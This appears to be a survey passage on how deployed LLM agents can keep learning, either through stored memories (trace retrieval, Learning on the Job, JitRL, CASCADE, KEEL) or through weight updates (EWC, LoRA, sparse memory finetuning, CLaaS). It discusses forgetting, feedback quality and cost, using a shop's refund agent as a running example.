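Raw traces can work surprisingly well. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, searched for similar past traces and put them in the input. Their agent completed 83.6% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, compared with 29.9% without memory. Reflexion, the best of the more elaborate memory systems they list, reached 42.7%, but they warn that this comparison is between papers with different set-ups. The traces also came from a scripted expert, so the agent was imitating that expert and not learning from its own work.

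*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) compared the two forms of memory in one experiment, using the same model and the agent's own attempts. The household tasks were of two similar types, putting an object somewhere and putting a *clean* object somewhere. After each attempt, the harness stored either the whole trace or about three general insights, such as that bowls are usually on countertops and tables. The agent practised on 200 tasks, then took a test of 100 new ones.

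The model completed 54% of the cleaning tasks without memory. An agent that had practised only on cleaning tasks reached 80.5% with traces and 65.5% with insights. When the agent had practised on the simpler task first, traces lost their advantage, with success rates of 71% for traces and 72% for insights. The traces from the simpler task covered taking an object, carrying it and putting it down, but not washing it. The earlier practice lowered success with traces by 26 percentage points on tasks that the model could not solve without memory, and raised it by about 5 points on the others.

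The shop could run into the same problem. The trace of an ordinary refund is an excellent guide to the next one, but it doesn't mention customs duty, so an agent that copies it for a parcel from abroad may leave out the duty. A firm can therefore rely on traces if its cases are very similar, but should be more careful with them if its cases vary.

### *Learning on the Job*

*Learning on the Job*, published by The Memory Company in July 2026, describes the experiment closest to the shop's situation. It tests the company's own memory system, Spark, on the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a bank's database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent gets no rules in advance and has to search for them in about 700 policy documents. Leading models succeed only about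 25% of the time, and even with the right documents placed directly in the input, the best models succeed about 40% of the time.

The experiment compared three versions of the agent. The first could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The second also had a memory store, and after each attempt it received only a pass or fail result. The third had the same store and results, but after each failure it also received the complete sequence of correct actions. The second and third versions wrote one lesson after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that". No version received feedback during a conversation with the customer.

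Each agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. All three versions ran on Mistral Large, a model that firms can host themselves, and two of them also ran on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Afterwards, each model attempted the tasks with a read-only copy of the store that the other model had built from corrections.

| Model | Memory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
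| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Own lessons from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Own lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Store built by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Store built by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

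The timing of the gains is good evidence that the lessons caused them. In the first round the three Mistral agents solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference that chance can explain. By the fourth round the agent with verdicts solved 14 and the agent with corrections solved 23, while the agent without memory had not improved. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 tasks to 48 with corrections.

The agent learned far more from corrections than from verdicts. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 after corrections and only 5 after verdicts. An agent told only that its answer is wrong must still find the right answer itself before it can save it. But after solving a task, the agent with verdicts solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, against 65% for the agent with corrections.

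One could object that the agent simply saved the answers, since a correction contained the right actions for a task it was about to meet again. *Learning on the Job* replies that each lesson is tied to a situation the agent has to recognise, that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, and that a different model could use the lessons. The first two replies are somewhat persuasive, but the third is weak because a saved answer would help any model that faces the same task.

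The first round is a better test of how general the lessons were. By the last tasks of that round, an agent's store held lessons from most of the others, yet overall it did no better in the round than an agent without memory. The lessons helped with the tasks they came from, but there is no sign that they helped with different ones. The paper suggests that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule, which is plausible. This kind of learning would still be useful in the shop, where the same refund question comes up every week, but it isn't the cumulative learning that Lampinen considers the real gap.

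The experiment also ran each condition only once, and its feedback was always correct. The Memory Company has an interest in the result, although it released its code and data so others can check it.

### Moving a store to another model

The cross-model result matters to firms because they replace models often. A firm that trains lessons into one model's weights has to train again when it changes models, but it can copy a memory store to the new model. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large did better with Claude's store than with its own. Part of the gap arose because Mistral could read Claude's full store from the first attempt but had to start its own from nothing. By the fourth round, when its own store was well filled, Mistral solved 24% of the tasks, much closer to the 29% it solved with Claude's store.

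More surprisingly, Claude also improved by reading the notes of a model that it easily outperforms. The two models fail at different tasks, so each model's notes contained information the other lacked. On tasks that the reader had never solved alone and the writer had solved at least once, the reader's success rate rose from zero to about 31%, whichever model was reading, though there were only seven such tasks for Claude.

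*ExpGraph* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) links past strategies and lessons from failures in a graph that is meant to work with any model. In *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an expensive model writes down a general strategy whenever it helps a cheap one. The cheap model can then look up the strategy when a similar question arrives, which reduced calls to the expensive model by up to 48%.

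Transferring notes from one model to another can also fail. *Learning on the Job* cites MemCollab, a 2026 system whose designers found that a model can do worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes also contain the first model's habits. A firm that changes models should therefore test the new model with the old notes before relying on them.

### Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning

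The systems described so far retrieve past cases that resemble the current one and leave the model to decide how to use them. But a similar case may not have gone well. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of past attempts to calculate which action to prefer.

After each attempt, a language model acting as evaluator gives every action a reward for its contribution to the outcome. The harness then stores a triplet: a short description of the situation *s*, the action *a*, and the return *G*, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. When the agent meets a new situation, the harness finds the most similar stored ones and makes three estimates:

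- V̂(s), the average return over all the retrieved cases
- Q̂(s, a), the average return over those in which the agent took action *a*
- Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s), the advantage, or how much better that action did than the average

A language model gives each option a score, z, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The method leaves the model alone and changes the scores:

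z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · Â(s, a)

The number β sets how strongly past experience counts.

Suppose the shop's agent can check either the order date or the delivery date, and its scores for them are 0.9 and 0.7, so it is slightly more likely to check the order date. The harness retrieves five similar cases. The agent used the order date in three of them, with returns of 0, 0 and 1, and the delivery date in two, with returns of 1 and 1. The average return over all five is 3/5 = 0.6. The advantage of the order date is 1/3 − 0.6 = −0.27, and that of the delivery date is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With β = 1, the scores become 0.63 and 1.1, and the probability of checking the delivery date rises from 45% to 61%. With β = 5, it would rise to 96%.

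The formula is the solution to a trade-off. Li and colleagues look for the new probabilities π′ that make the following expression as large as possible:

E[Â(s, a)] − (1/β) · KL(π′ ‖ π)

The first term is the expected advantage. The second is a penalty for departing from the model's original probabilities π, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best π′(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) · exp(β · Â(s, a)), and taking its logarithm gives the addition above. The proof shows that the formula makes the best use of the estimates, but the estimates may still be wrong. If the evaluator wrongly gives a good action a low estimate, the formula will make the agent less likely to choose it.

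An action that nobody has tried in similar cases has no average return. The harness sometimes gives such an action an optimistic estimate so that the agent occasionally explores. The estimate includes a bonus that shrinks as relevant cases accumulate.

Li and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a collection of working websites that includes a shop, a forum and an administration panel. The agent attempted each task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt it succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% for an agent that learned nothing and 43.0% for one that filled its input with transcripts of past attempts. In one example, an agent looking for customer reviews first preferred the "Catalog" menu, with a score of 0.90 against 0.70 for "Marketing". Because past attempts had shown that the reviews were under "Marketing", the scores changed to 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing".

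Li and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from the formula by retrieving the same information and giving it to the agent as text instead. On the administration site, average success was 39.5% without learning, 48.4% with the text and 52.3% with the formula. On the forum, the figures were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from remembering the right cases, and the formula added three or four percentage points.

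These agents also learned things that carried over between tasks. When Li and colleagues limited an agent to memories from other tasks, its success rate rose from 23% to 37% on the shopping site, but only from 37% to 39% on GitLab, a site for managing code. More can carry over between tasks on the same website, which share menus and pages, than between the bank's separate rules.

The paper also reports that the method beat WebRL, which trains a model's weights, by 60% to 46% on one set of tasks. That comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods used different base models. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $290 for the memory method and $9,900 for WebRL. However, the memory method can only choose among actions that the model proposes.

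### CASCADE

*CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) also uses an explicit rule, but to choose which past case the agent should read. It builds on case-based reasoning, an old idea in AI that the same research community had already applied to language model agents in *Memento* (2025). According to besthub.dev's *How CASCADE Enables LLM Agents to Learn from Experience During Live Deployment*, CASCADE puts one retrieved case into the model's input and stores the new answer as a case only if the feedback is positive.

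Choosing the case is difficult because the system only finds out how well the chosen case worked. If it always picks the case with the best record, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying new cases, it wastes attempts on bad ones. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play. The problem here is a *contextual* bandit because the best case depends on the customer's question.

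CASCADE's choice rule, Neural-LinLogUCB, is an upper-confidence-bound method. Such methods add an uncertainty bonus to each option's estimated chance of success and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose a simple version uses a bonus of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of times the agent has used a case. Case A has led to a correct refund decision in 14 of 20 uses, and case B in 1 of 2. Case A scores 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 and case B scores 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21, so the agent tries B. If B's record then reaches 5 successes in 10 uses, its score falls to 0.82 and the agent goes back to A. CASCADE replaces these counts with a neural network that takes both the question and the case as input, so it can estimate how useful a case will be for a question it has never seen.

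The goal is to keep regret low over the whole deployment. Regret is how many more successes the agent would have had if it had always made the best choices. This is sensible for a firm, because the agent experiments on real customers, who are worse off when an experiment fails. A shop might reasonably forbid experiments on expensive orders.

CASCADE is limited by storing only successes. An agent that always gets customs cases wrong will never store one, so it has nothing to retrieve for the next one. The banking experiment suggests that this matters, since verdicts alone enabled Mistral to solve only 5 of the 84 tasks it otherwise could not. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) describes a related system that records every outcome, including failures. It uses a bandit to decide, without an extra language model call, when to distil retrieved records into general guidance.

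### When old and new notes compete

Old notes stay in the store, but newer ones can crowd them out of the search results. Hu, Long and Wang measured this kind of forgetting by taking an agent's score on task A after it had learned A and then B, and subtracting its score after it had learned only A. A negative result means that learning B made the agent worse at A.

The clearest loss occurred in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms. Task A mixed several jobs, such as picking up objects and opening doors, while task B always meant finding an object. When the harness stored every insight as a separate entry, learning B reduced success on A by 10 points. Practice on B produced many nearly identical notes about searching a grid systematically. When the agent returned to A, these notes filled the search results, and the useful notes about doors no longer appeared. Hu and colleagues call this memory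 dilution.

When the harness stored all the insights from one attempt as a bundle, it avoided the loss, and success on A did not change. But it also gained less from A when it moved on to B, 9 points compared with 15 for separate notes. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the same trade-off between plasticity and stability that affects learning through weight updates.

Practising on task A first raised the agent's score on task B by 15 points, from 32% to 47%, but the same model scored 49% without any memory. Separate notes had made the agent considerably worse at B, and the earlier practice only made up for that loss. The evidence for forgetting is also weak. No other combination of task and design lost more than 5.5 points, and with 100 test tasks and two runs, differences of that size could easily be chance. The study shows that forgetting can return through retrieval and convincingly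 explains how, but it can't show how often this happens.

Because of this mechanism, a large memory store can make an agent perform worse. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that unrestricted growth harms agents' performance, partly because errors in old entries spread to new ones. A harness could limit dilution by merging near-duplicate entries or by reserving some search results for rare topics.

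### Testing each lesson against later evidence

*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) presents KEEL, a system designed to keep a memory store both small and correct. KEEL combines lessons from failures with "expertise", the paper's term for procedures that the system extracts from the agent's own successes and saves as skill files.

After each task, an automatic verifier runs several checks on the result. A language model then links each passed or failed check to something the agent did. This is more precise than a single verdict, since an attempt can fail overall and still contain good work. Suppose the shop's agent counts the days correctly but refunds the wrong amount. A single verdict would count against both steps, but separate checks would show that only the refund was wrong.

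KEEL also divides a skill into individual claims and gives each one a status. The claim "count from delivery" might start as provisional and become confirmed once the agent has used it in a later task and passed the relevant check. Direct evidence against it would change its status to contradicted. The system would then hide the claim from the agent but keep it on record. A corrected version must enter as a new claim and needs its own supporting evidence.

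Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families, covering fields such as finance and data science. The tasks in each family get harder, and the agent attempts each one only once, so it can't benefit from seeing the same task again. This makes SkillFlow a stricter test than the banking experiment.

| Model | No stored knowledge | SkillFlow's own method | KEEL |
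|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 53.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 42.2% | 44.0% |

The gain for Opus is large, about 36 more tasks. For GPT-5.4 it is only seven tasks, which could be luck in a single run. KEEL and SkillFlow's own method scored the same on the first task of each family, when neither had learned anything yet. On the second to eighth tasks, KEEL scored on average 11.9 points higher than agents with no stored knowledge, which suggests that KEEL's agents benefited from earlier work.

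With Opus, lessons alone reached 63.9% and skills alone reached 59.0%. Adding skills to lessons gained only three tasks, so most of the value came from the record of mistakes. This is a strong reason to store mistakes as well as successes.

One model, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse with KEEL, falling from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not be able to interpret the extra material or judge reliably which action caused which result. Mistral Large, another fairly weak agent, had gained from simple "when, then" rules in the banking experiment, so elaborate memory stores may need a more capable model than simple ones do.

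### Cost, reversal and feedback

Written memory is cheaper than training, but it still adds cost. KEEL raised the cost of a task with Opus from $0.19 to $0.80, and a firm could instead spend that money on a better model or on several attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol with no stored knowledge solved more tasks than Opus did with SkillFlow's own method. Buyers therefore need other comparisons besides the gain over the same agent without memory, which a later section defines more exactly.

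A supervisor can delete a wrong lesson from the store, but the mistake is harder to undo once the system has derived other lessons from it. The Memory Company's Spark combines related lessons into new ones that no agent wrote, and a wrong lesson could survive in these after someone deletes the original. Recording the evidence for every claim, as KEEL does, would help the supervisor trace the affected lessons.

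None of these experiments resembles months of real work. Hu and colleagues' longest sequence was 400 attempts, which an agent with 200 customers a day would complete in two days. The rules in the bank also did not change between rounds, so the experiment could not test whether an agent discards outdated lessons. A memory store could look excellent after four rounds and still fill up with duplicates and outdated rules by the end of the year.

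Feedback is the larger obstacle. The banking agents learned from a database with a known correct state, and KEEL learned from automatic checks. *Learning on the Job* acknowledges that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. Some of it is also biased. A customer who receives a refund that the shop didn't owe is unlikely to complain, so an agent that treats silence as success would learn to refund everyone. In the epilepsy clinic, the system can compare its suggestion with the physician's prescription on the same day, but that teaches it only to agree with the physician. It may take months to find out whether the drug controlled the patient's seizures, and by then the dose may have changed and the patient may be taking another drug as well.

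## Experiments with agents whose weights are updated

A firm can train the agent's model on the firm's cases instead of keeping notes. The agent then doesn't need to retrieve lessons, but the training may make the model worse at other tasks.

### From a trace to new weights

Someone first has to choose which traces to train on. The shop's agent handled 200 customers on Monday, but most of those cases are of little use for training because nobody said whether the agent got them right. If 12 of them received a verdict or a correction, those 12 are the day's training material.

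The feedback then has to become a training signal, a quantity that determines which outputs the training makes more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the supervisor writes the reply that the agent should have given. If x is the input and y is her reply, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives her reply, so the quantity shrinks as the reply becomes more likely.

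Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written reply. The agent's own reply y earns a reward, perhaps 1 for a correct refund decision and 0 for a wrong one, and training minimises

−A(x, y) · log π(y | x)

where A is the reply's advantage over the average of comparable replies. A reply with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Self-distillation can use a supervisor's remark such as "count from delivery". The same model processes the case twice, once as a student that gets only the customer's message and once as a teacher that also gets the remark, so the teacher's answer is better informed. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's, and eventually the model answers as if the remark were in its input.

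Whatever the signal, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect it, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this for many batches of examples. The firm then runs the new version on test cases, including old ones unrelated to refunds. If the new version passes, the server loads it in place of the old one. A careful firm keeps the old weights in case it needs to restore them.

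### What a live agent lacks

Before release, developers usually let a model try each training task many times. GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The difference is called the advantage. If successes earn 1, failures earn 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. A deployed agent gets only one attempt, since it can't send a customer 16 different replies to the same message. In a group of one, the average equals the reward, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

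Feedback is also scarce and narrow. A dozen corrections about refunds, for example, are far less varied than the text that made the model generally capable. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, warn that repeated training on such material is especially likely to damage general abilities. Their example is learning a user's preference from one message.

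A model learns as readily from a bad training signal as from a good one. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Such price changes depend heavily on luck, so the training must often have rewarded poor reasoning and punished good reasoning. Training with GRPO made the model worse on past years as well as future ones. If the shop's agent learned a wrong lesson in this way, the supervisor could restore last week's version, but she would also lose everything useful it had learned since.

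### Ways to limit forgetting

The oldest remedy for catastrophic forgetting is to mix old examples into each round of training. Lin and colleagues accept that this works but object that the amount of old data grows as the model learns more. Large models also go through several stages of training, and it is hard to know which old examples would preserve what the model learned in all of them. A business using a model whose developer never released the training data doesn't have the original examples to mix in. It could ask the model to generate substitutes, as earlier researchers have tried.

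Another approach leaves the old data out and restrains the weights directly. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, introduced elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's old answers depend on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters overall. Suppose λ is 2, and training moves two weights by 0.5 each. If F is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other, the penalties are 2.5 and 0.025. Training will therefore mostly change weights that matter little to the old task. Networks trained this way learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, and several Atari games,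 with much less forgetting than networks trained normally. But each new job adds to the weights that the firm wants to protect, which leaves fewer that can change freely for the next job.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model keeps its weights in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses

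W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a "rank" of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The addition is a separate file that takes little compute to train and is easy to remove. It protects against forgetting less than one might expect, because the model still uses it on every input, including inputs about exchanges or the weather. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training with LoRA causes less forgetting than full training but also less learning.

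The paper's own method, sparse memory finetuning, is meant to change only the part of the model needed to learn a new fact. It requires a model in which one ordinary layer has been replaced by a memory layer, a table of about a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer runs four parallel searches, each finding the 32 slots whose keys match best, and passes a weighted mix of their values to the rest of the model. Most slots are not used in any one answer.

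Training all the slots that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

The first factor is the share of the new batch's lookups that go to slot i. In the second factor, |B| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n(i) is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot that receives 5% of the new lookups but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.05 · log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot that receives only 2% of the new lookups but appears in 9 ordinary batches scores 0.02 · log(1001/10) ≈ 0.09, so the method trains this slot and not the first.

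To test this, Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, updating the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions outside the training. The score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which had learned the new facts at least as well. However, the model was very small by current standards, and it was taught facts rather than how to carry out a job. The method also requires a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) addresses this by adding them to an existing model. It reports quick learning with minimal forgetting, while ordinary training severely damaged the model's performance on school-level maths problems.

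### Training on the model's own outputs

The last remedy is to change what the model trains on. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught the same new tasks by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, using a small language model for maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model for picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare those that were equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on unrelated older tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them considerably for the same skill at the new task. In maths, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the older tasks.

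The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old model and the new one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of weights changed did so reliably. The more a model has changed how it answers questions on the new task, the more it tends to have forgotten about everything else. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small artificial task and 71% in the language models.

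The artificial task shows why reinforcement learning has an advantage. A network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must classify it as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 2, 4 and 8 are all correct. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones, so a network that already tends to answer "4" continues to do so. If the label in supervised training happens to be "8", training changes the network's answer for no benefit. In the shop, the supervisor's model reply might differ from the agent's usual replies in length, tone and greeting as well as in the date it counts from, and training on her reply changes all of these.

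Supervised training can also limit forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers, trained it on those with the supervised method, and got even less forgetting than with reinforcement learning. So the supervisor could probably reduce forgetting by editing the agent's own reply as lightly as possible instead of writing a new one. However, a model can learn from its own outputs only if some of them are good. If an agent never checks the delivery date, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to strengthen.

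### Forgetting that is only apparent

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng and colleagues argue that much of the decline in test scores reflects lost task alignment, where the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it in the way the task requires. In their controlled experiments, the first steps of training on a new task disturbed this alignment. Freezing the model's lowest layers during training substantially reduced the decline. These findings fit Lampinen's account of forgetting.

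Some experiments may overstate forgetting because of how they score answers. Harrington and colleagues trained a model on tool use, then on financial questions, then on biology, with a different answer format for each subject. They gave a correct answer in the wrong format a score of zero. If the model answered a financial question correctly after the biology stage but used the biology format, it would therefore appear to have forgotten its finance.

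If an updated agent suddenly fails at exchanges, a firm can easily check whether it has lost the skill by adding one worked example to the input and trying again. If the score recovers, the skill is mostly intact, and a little further training may restore the agent's performance. If the skill is lost, the agent would need retraining on the old cases, assuming the firm kept them.

### CLaaS

Most of these experiments used prepared training sets. In *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system for the harder situation in which an agent encounters each case once and must learn while it works. The agent's harness sends requests to CLaaS as it would to any chat model. CLaaS runs the model on one graphics processor and trains it on another.

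Each finished attempt goes into a replay buffer, a temporary store, together with its reward. Once the buffer holds enough attempts, the training program draws a random batch, updates a LoRA adapter, and loads the result into the running model without stopping the agent. When the buffer is full, new attempts replace the oldest ones, and each attempt also expires after a set number of training updates. The buffer allows several updates from each attempt, since attempts can't be repeated. It holds only recent work, unlike the older data that is mixed into training to prevent forgetting.

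Reuse creates a problem of its own, because the model keeps changing while the attempt stays the same. An attempt from twenty updates ago records what an earlier model did. CLaaS corrects for this with a ratio, ρ, which divides the probability that the current model gives to an output by the probability that the earlier model gave it. For each token, training then maximises

min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

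where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose a word from a successful attempt had a probability of 20% when the agent wrote it and has one of 30% now. Then ρ is 1.5. If ε is 0.2, the formula counts it as 1.2, and training gains nothing by making the word likelier still. That stops one old success from pulling the model too far.

Fallah and colleagues could not use GRPO because it needs several attempts at the same task. They instead tried three methods that can learn from a single attempt: PPO, REINFORCE++ and self-distillation. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. REINFORCE++ calculates advantages from the rewards alone. Self-distillation can also learn from feedback in words.

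In the test, an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to obey several complicated rules in its instructions while an attacker, another model playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. Before any learning, the attacker cut the agent's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The agent then went through 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. After each batch, the researchers measured its performance on the batches it had already seen and on those still to come. The results are averages over nine runs.

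| Method | Success on batches still to come | Points lost on earlier batches | Success on all batches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The last column slightly overstates the agent's performance, because the agent had trained on those scenarios. But on scenarios it had not yet seen, it reached 61.2%, more than twice the starting rate, after at most 80 single attempts. Including past examples in the input did not help.

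The results depended heavily on the replay buffer. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the buffer's maximum age rose from 1 update to 5 and then to 25, but at 50 training became unstable and performance collapsed. Self-distillation tolerated a maximum age of 50, which may partly explain why it did so well. Fallah and colleagues tuned such settings by hand for each method. A firm whose agent learns from live customers can't rerun the same period with different settings, so it would have to find safe ones in a simulation first.

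CLaaS is the best evidence so far that an agent can improve its weights from single attempts. However, the experiment covered only one task, with one small model and a hundred scenarios, and an automatic checker scored every attempt correctly and immediately. It therefore did not test whether an agent can learn this way from sparse feedback. Its measure of forgetting covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so an agent could score well on it despite losing the ability to handle other kinds, such as a parcel from abroad.

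### Context against weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared notes and training on the same tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B. The 109 tasks came from four settings in which earlier tasks could help with later ones: repairing one code library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to one financial database. The agent attempted each task before learning from it, and only that first attempt counted. The researchers ran every method on five task orders.

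The context methods put whole past attempts into the input, up to a limit. The best of the four kept only successful attempts and stopped adding more once they reached the limit. The weight methods trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO or self-distillation.

| What the agent did after each task | Code library | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
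| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Kept past successes in its input | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Kept successes and used self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Kept successes and used GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone gave by far the larger gain. The records of past attempts contained facts that the agent would otherwise have had to rediscover, such as where the code for a feature was or how to call an app. Agents with these records looked up far fewer things and finished sooner.

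On the database tasks, agents with past attempts in their input also became careless and increasingly submitted queries without running them first. They had the general procedure from earlier tasks but skipped the check that the new task needed. Adding GRPO largely fixed this, and the agents still saved effort. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill of $119 equally among four people, including the person who had paid. In one run with past attempts alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. In a run with GRPO as well, it calculated $29.75 and checked the three requests by reading them back before submitting. With GRPO it got this task right in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 without.

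GRPO helped more with a weaker context method than with the best one. With the best method, it raised the average by only 2.2 points, which could be chance given the variation between runs. With a weaker method, which kept failures as well as successes, it added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 test sequences. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning corrects bad habits that the stored attempts encourage. This is plausible but unproven, because they didn't test a harness that forces the agent to check its work. A firm should try that first, because adding a line to the harness costs much less than a training run.

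The experiment also gave the agent sixteen attempts at each task, each from a fresh start, which a live agent doesn't get. This helped both routes. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success to keep from sixteen attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶), compared with 10% from a single attempt.

CLaaS and this study seem to contradict each other. In CLaaS, weight updates were far better than examples in the input, and self-distillation was the best method. Here, examples beat weight updates, and self-distillation by itself was slightly worse than doing nothing. The most likely explanation is that the agents had different things to learn. The location of a file can be written down and reused. An agent under attack gets less from transcripts of old attacks, because the attacker changes its approach, and it needs to learn to follow its instructions more consistently.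 The studies also used different models, and only one allowed repeated attempts, so settling the question would require testing both kinds of task in one experiment.

Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods over a longer succession of changes. They worked with prepared data in stages, so most of their tests concern models rather than agents at work. If R(i, j) is the score on stage j after training up to stage i, and there are K stages, they define two averages:

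- Backward transfer: the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over every stage but the last
- Forward transfer: the average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over every stage but the first

Suppose the shop trains an agent on refunds and then on exchanges. Its refund score is 80% after the first stage and 70% after the second, so backward transfer is −10 points, which indicates forgetting. Its exchange score was 50% at the start and 56% after training on refunds alone, so forward transfer is 6 points.

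In the sequence of tool use, finance and biology, GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes, improved the finance score by almost 40%. It then lost nearly all of this gain in the biology stage, when it rewrote the same instructions for biology. Only a form of self-distillation, in which the model from the previous stage acts as the teacher, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. This is an advantage of updating weights, although GEPA's loss looks avoidable, since a firm could keep separate instructions for finance and biology.

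The results were less clear for changing facts. The researchers trained the models on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and checked whether the models retained unchanged facts. Self-distillation initially appeared to halve the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15 (where 1 is perfect), but many of the "changes" were only reformatted text. After the researchers cleaned the data and gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the drop disappeared, along with most of the learning. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with about 0.17 without training. A dated line in a file still looks much more dependable for a rule that changes every December.

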